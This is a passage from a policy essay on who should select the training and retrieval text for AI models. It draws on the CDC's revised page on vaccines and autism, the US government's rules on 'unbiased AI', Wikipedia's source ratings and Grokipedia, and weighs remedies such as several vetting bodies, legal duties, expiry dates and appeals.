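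A system can also try to keep outdated documents from reaching the model. Ordinary retrieval ranks documents by how closely they resemble the question, and *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that this barely distinguishes a policy that allows 30 days from its amended version, which allows 60. It cites a version-tracking system that answered 90 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 58 per cent for ordinary retrieval. When Ahmed and colleagues ranked documents partly by date, the rate at which outdated ones misled the models fell by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. Wrong dates could put the outdated document first.

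A model sometimes gives its memorised answer even when the retrieved document is right. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) found this with facts that change over time. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models kept a memorised answer more often when the fact was common in their training text, but its own tests found that the effect varied between models. An authority's most widely repeated errors could therefore be the hardest to correct through retrieval.

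Retrieval also can't supply a correction that nobody has made. In 1975 it would have returned the latest baby books, many of which still recommended putting babies to sleep on their fronts.

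## Who should choose the text

Retrieval can deliver a correction within hours, but somebody has to choose its sources, just as somebody has to choose the text for pretraining. The plausible choosers are AI developers, governments, professional and scientific bodies, open communities such as Wikipedia, and several competing bodies. A good chooser would know the subject, resist capture, hear appeals, correct mistakes quickly and keep well-argued minority views. The table gives a rough comparison.

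| Chooser | Expertise | Exposure to capture | Appeals | Speed of correction | Minority views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Strong on data, thin on most subjects | Owners, customers and governments | Rarely any | Fast once the company decides to act | Up to the company |
| Government | Can call on specialists | High, above all on politics | Courts, where they are independent | Fast to issue orders, slow to admit error | Poor where the state has a stake |
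| Professional or scientific body | Best in its own field | Funders and members' interests | Usually internal | Often years between guidelines | Often outvoted and left out |
| Open community | Uneven | Small groups on little-watched pages | Public and open to anyone | Minutes to years | Kept if accepted sources cover them |
| Several competing bodies | Varies | Easier to capture one, harder to capture all | A rejected text can go elsewhere | Set by the quickest body | Good if the bodies are independent |

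AI developers choose most training text today. They can change a corpus faster than anyone else, but they employ few specialists in fields such as kidney disease, and their public summaries of training data are too vague for outsiders to contest a decision. Competition offers some protection because users who distrust one company's model can try another, but it offers less when the companies all start from the same web archive.

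Professional bodies know their subjects best, but they don't always have good evidence for their advice. The American Academy of Pediatrics based its old advice on peanuts only on expert opinion, but it had decades of research to support it in 2025, when it defended childhood vaccines against the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) would appear on almost any list of trusted medical sources. An archived copy of its public web page *Autism and Vaccines* (2024) reported no link between any vaccine ingredient and autism. The version posted on 19 November 2025 calls the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies have not ruled out a link with infant vaccines. It also says that health authorities have ignored studies that support a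 link. The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", stayed, with an asterisk and a note that it remained only because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee, Bill Cassidy.

According to a report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the CDC's revised page on autism and vaccines cited no new research, and CDC scientists had not known about the change. *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines* (CBS News) quotes officials as saying that political appointees in the health department made the change without input from the relevant staff. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said he had ordered it himself, according to KFF Health News.

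Part of the new text is accurate. Official reviews in 2012, 2014 and 2021 found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. But a shortage of studies is not a sign of harm, and no number of studies can completely rule out a rare effect. If the CDC had to do so, it could not call any food or medicine free of any side effect.

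The text also uses evidence selectively. A large Danish study found no increased risk of neurodevelopmental disorders from the aluminium in vaccines. The CDC's page counters this with a result from the study's supplementary figures, which showed a 67 per cent higher risk of Asperger's syndrome for each extra milligram among children born between 2007 and 2018. A study that makes many comparisons will often produce a few striking results by chance. With 20 independent comparisons and no real effects, there is still a 64 per cent chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5 per cent level.

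Medical and scientific bodies rejected the change at once. Michigan Public's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025) quotes the academy's president, Susan Kressly, citing more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998 that covered over 5.6 million people. The National Foundation for Infectious Diseases (NFID, 2025) organised and published a joint letter of protest to Cassidy's committee. National autism and disability organisations called the new claim false in AUCD's *Leading Autism and Disability Organizations Statement on CDC's Vaccines and Autism Page* (2025). The World Health Organization, using research published through 2025, also concluded that the most rigorous studies do not support a causal link.

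The disputed claim stayed on the page after an edit in July 2026. Disability Scoop's *CDC Faces Renewed Criticism Over Stance On Autism, Vaccines* (2026) reports that the CDC replaced the note about Cassidy with one stating that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism, and left the rest unchanged. Cassidy called this a sign of good faith and agreed to back Erica Schwartz, the nominee for CDC director, whom the Senate later confirmed. But he still called the page wrong. Helen Tager-Flusberg, who leads a coalition of more than 300 autism scientists, objected to the new note as well, because researchers know a great deal about the causes, which are mainly genetic. In August, Seitz and Armour's *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (2026) reported that Kennedy's own research had not yet produced evidence of a link.

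The page also cited a retracted 2010 paper that had reported more autism among boys vaccinated against hepatitis B. Retraction Watch's *Journal retracts study linking hepatitis vaccine to autism* reports that the journal retracted it in May 2026, citing an overstated conclusion and a "critically small" number of autism cases (31). Neither author agreed with the retraction. NOTUS's *The CDC's Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism* found that the page still cited the paper after the July edit.

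A developer that had approved the CDC's whole website would have accepted the old page on 18 November and a page saying nearly the opposite two days later, without anyone deciding to accept the change. Approving dated versions of pages would be safer. When a page reversed its position, a specialist could check whether new evidence supported the change and whether comparable bodies had also changed their advice. The CDC's new text would have failed both checks. The American reversal on peanuts would have passed the first check, because a large trial supported it.

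### Neutrality in the AI that the US government buys

The same administration has set its own standard of truthfulness for AI. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, lets agencies buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order applies only to government purchases. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes a passage advising the government to be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market. The order is much narrower than China's rules, which cover the training text of public chatbots. Still, a company that sells one model to everyone might change it for everyone to keep its federal contracts.

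The White House budget office (OMB) issued detailed guidance that December in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The first principle requires models to put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and to acknowledge uncertainty "where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The second bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors must measure and disclose political bias, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. Government Executive (2025) reports that agencies must also review existing contracts and change those that do not comply. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and in May the Department of Energy (2026)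 issued instructions for its own contracts.

These principles sound reasonable, and requiring models to acknowledge uncertainty could discourage the overconfidence that vetting may cause. But the party that defines bias has a stake in the definition. The order calls "diversity, equity, and inclusion" one of the most pervasive and destructive ideologies in AI, and Michigan Public (2025) reports that the order's definition of bias also covers critical race theory and "transgenderism". The order names no right-wing ideology. A future administration could keep both principles and replace the examples with its opponents' ideas.

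The CDC's page shows how such a rule could go wrong even on a medical question. Suppose a federal agency tests whether a model knows that vaccines do not cause autism. The research supports saying so plainly, but an official could cite the CDC's page as contradictory information and mark the answer down for ignoring uncertainty. The two principles wouldn't settle such a dispute, because they don't specify who decides which information is reliable.

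### Wikipedia's list of sources and its rival

Wikipedia's volunteers have built the most detailed public list of source ratings. When editors repeatedly argue about an outlet, they discuss it on a public noticeboard and record the result. The main ratings run from "generally reliable" through "no consensus" and "generally unreliable" to "deprecated", which means that editors should almost never cite the source. In 2017 the *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper, became the first deprecated source. A separate blacklist blocks links to some sites.

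The ratings can depend on subject and date. Editors treat Fox News as generally unreliable on politics and science but reliable on most other news. They rate *Newsweek* as generally reliable before 2013 but judge later articles case by case, because the magazine changed hands and its standards fell. A list of medical sources could likewise rate CDC pages from before and after November 2025 separately.

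Critics see political bias in these choices. In September 2025 Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia who became one of its fiercest critics, called on the site to abolish source blacklists and allow competing articles on the same subject. The next month the Republican senator Ted Cruz wrote to the Wikimedia Foundation to question the site's ratings of conservative outlets. Editors reply that the ratings reflect an outlet's record of checking facts and correcting mistakes, and that anyone can reopen a discussion. But the editors who join a discussion don't represent readers as a whole, and an unbalanced group could misjudge an outlet. Critics can dispute particular ratings, however, only because the editors publish them. Most AI developers do not publish such ratings.

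Public discussion works less well where few people are watching. A small group of nationalist administrators controlled Croatian Wikipedia for about a decade until 2020 and slanted its articles on the Second World War. Errors also persist through ordinary inattention. In *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that 71.6 per cent of 1,181 citations of retracted papers in the English edition needed repair. Editors had added 51.5 per cent of all the citations before the retraction and another 20.1 per cent afterwards with no proper warning.

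The citations that needed repair persisted for a median of 3.68 years. By that measure, the CDC was not unusually slow when it left its retracted study up for two months. Articles with uncorrected citations had received over 250 million views by October 2024, although most readers probably never looked at those citations. The delay also partly reflects a strict definition of repair. Shi and colleagues counted a citation as repaired only if editors removed it or added a warning in the body of the article, not just in the reference list.

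Repairs tended to come sooner when the program RetractionBot had flagged the paper, which suggests that cheap automation could help. They tended to come later when other researchers had cited the paper often, perhaps because editors hesitate to challenge a source that looks authoritative. These are correlations, so neither explanation is certain. Such hesitation would be a particular concern for a vetted corpus, since a vetting body would probably favour highly cited papers.

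Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk regards as biased. Readers can suggest changes, but they cannot make them or vote on a source. The company's AI decides which suggestions to accept. When the queue of suggestions froze, readers had no other editors to turn to. Many of the first articles were also close copies of Wikipedia's, so agreement between the two encyclopedias on those subjects added no evidence that a claim was true.

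### Several bodies instead of one

American medicine has competing authorities on vaccines. Brown (2026), in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance*, reports that many paediatricians no longer feel they can send families to the CDC for reliable information, so some doctors and health departments are writing their own guidance. Parents now have to decide which advice to follow, and some will choose badly. But sound advice is still available without the CDC, the main national source, which would be much harder to achieve if every doctor relied on a single list controlled by the federal health department.

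*Truthful AI* considers having several bodies as a safeguard against capture and rigidity. Evans and colleagues distinguish between bodies that judge challenged statements and bodies that certify whole AI systems as truthful. Either kind could be public or run by the industry. They advise judging each case on its evidence, which would have protected a body that had learned to defer to the CDC against the agency's errors. This takes a lot of work, so a body vetting training text could probably do it only for contested claims and sudden reversals.

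Their other main safeguard is freedom to disagree openly. An AI system should be able to propose an unpopular view as long as it doesn't present the view as established. In April 2020, a model following this rule could have reported that the World Health Organization denied airborne spread of COVID-19, that some aerosol researchers disagreed, and that their argument looked strong. To do this well, a model would need the researchers' papers in its training corpus.

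Evans and colleagues also worry that having more bodies creates more opportunities for capture. That depends on how the bodies' decisions combine. Suppose each of five bodies has a 10 per cent chance of being captured, independently of the others, and judges correctly unless captured. The table gives the chance that captured bodies could get a false text approved or a true one rejected.

| Rule for admitting a text | Could get a false text in | Could keep a true text out |
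|---|---|---|
| One body decides alone | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of five can admit it | 41% | 0.001% |
| At least three of five must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

The worry is therefore justified if a developer can choose the most lenient body, or if every body has a veto. Majority voting reduces both risks to less than a tenth of their level with a single body, but this calculation assumes that the bodies err independently. If one government appoints all five, or all five copy the same guideline, they may fail together, which would bring the chance of failure back to nearly 10 per cent. Separate institutions may also follow one another's judgement, as the journals did when they deferred to the health authorities on airborne COVID-19.

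Majority voting would also exclude a correct view that only one body accepted. Developers could avoid this by keeping such text in the corpus and labeling it with the bodies that had approved and rejected it. Competing models trained on different bodies' lists would preserve the view too, but users would have to compare the models' answers to notice it.

### A legal duty to tell the truth

Another option is to let developers choose their text and hold them responsible for what their models tell people. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) propose a duty to reduce "careless speech", meaning confident, plausible answers with subtle errors, oversimplifications or slanted information. They consider it more dangerous than obvious invention because it can mislead experts as well as the public, and because the damage to shared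 knowledge builds up slowly.

European law imposes few duties of this kind. Those that Wachter and colleagues found are often vague and mostly bind particular professions, sectors or public institutions. The most promising precedent, in their view, is a German case in which the Federal Court of Justice held Google liable for defamatory, automatically generated search suggestions. Google hadn't written the suggestions by hand, just as developers don't write a model's answers. But defamation harms an identifiable person who can sue. If a model slightly misstates the history of a war to a million people, there may be no obvious claimant.

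Wachter and colleagues want providers to bring models closer to the truth through open, democratic processes and to draw on more diverse and representative sources. Their proposal doesn't call for vetted text. They argue that removing every falsehood before release would require a rigid idea of truth and an exhaustive, widely accepted body of knowledge to check against.

A duty to represent several sources matters because a duty that covered only false statements could encourage developers to remove dissent. A model that recommended a drug without mentioning the trials against it might never state anything false, but it would breach the duty to represent several sources. That duty would need limits, or tobacco companies could have demanded equal space for research they funded to create doubt.

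Courts have advantages as judges of truth because they hear both sides, give reasons in public and allow appeals. But they are slow, and on a technical question they would have to rely on the same experts and agencies whose reliability might be in dispute. The duty remains a proposal, and in 2025 the European Commission withdrew a draft directive on AI liability that the researchers had considered as one route to it.

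### Lists, expiry dates, appeals and minority reports

Publishing a list of excluded sources lets outsiders find mistakes in it, as Wikipedia's critics try to do. It can also help preserve what the list excludes. Thomas James, the first librarian of the Bodleian Library in Oxford, used the Catholic Church's Index of Prohibited Books as a guide to which books to collect. But propagandists can also see which of their websites a developer has blocked and move to new ones. To limit this, the developer could delay publishing recent additions, or publish only its reasons and let an independent auditor see the full list.

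Expiry dates force someone to reconsider an old judgement. The budget office's memo on AI neutrality lapses on 11 December 2027 unless the office's director decides otherwise, according to Digital Policy Alert. Wikipedia's editors mark a rating as stale if nobody has discussed the source for four years, although the rating usually stays in force. In medicine, the US government's National Guideline Clearinghouse, a public database, accepted only guidelines that their authors had written or reviewed within the previous five years. It closed in 2018 when its funding ended.

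A five-year limit would have forced a review of the American advice on peanuts in 2005, and a careful reviewer might have dropped it for lack of evidence. The limit would not have helped with the World Health Organization's error about airborne COVID-19, which the organization corrected in under two years. It also would not have helped much with the advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts if the reviewers had asked the same experts again. Expiry works best when text is removed by default and those who want to keep it must justify it.

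Wikipedia and social media allow appeals, and Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company's decisions about individual posts. American federal agencies must also consider requests to correct what they publish, under the Data Quality Act. The CDC's changed page cites that act as justification, which shows that a quality rule gives little protection when the people applying it want a particular answer. Critics can request a correction under the same act, but the request goes first to the agency that made the change. An appeal on training text would be more useful if it went to people whom the original vetting body did not appoint.

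Courts offer a good example of keeping a minority report. In 1896 the US Supreme Court upheld racial segregation on trains by seven votes to one. The official reports printed Justice John Marshall Harlan's dissent alongside the ruling, so lawyers could still read and cite it in 1954, when the court unanimously ruled against segregation in public schools. The dissent was clearly marked as such and had no legal force.

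A vetting body could keep every document it excluded, with a dated reason and any objection from its own members. Common Crawl preserves a great deal of web text that developers rejected, but it doesn't record why they rejected it. Storage would cost little compared with training a model. The body could restore documents if it later changed its mind, and in the meantime researchers could use them to test how vetting affects overconfidence in models, which hasn't been done.
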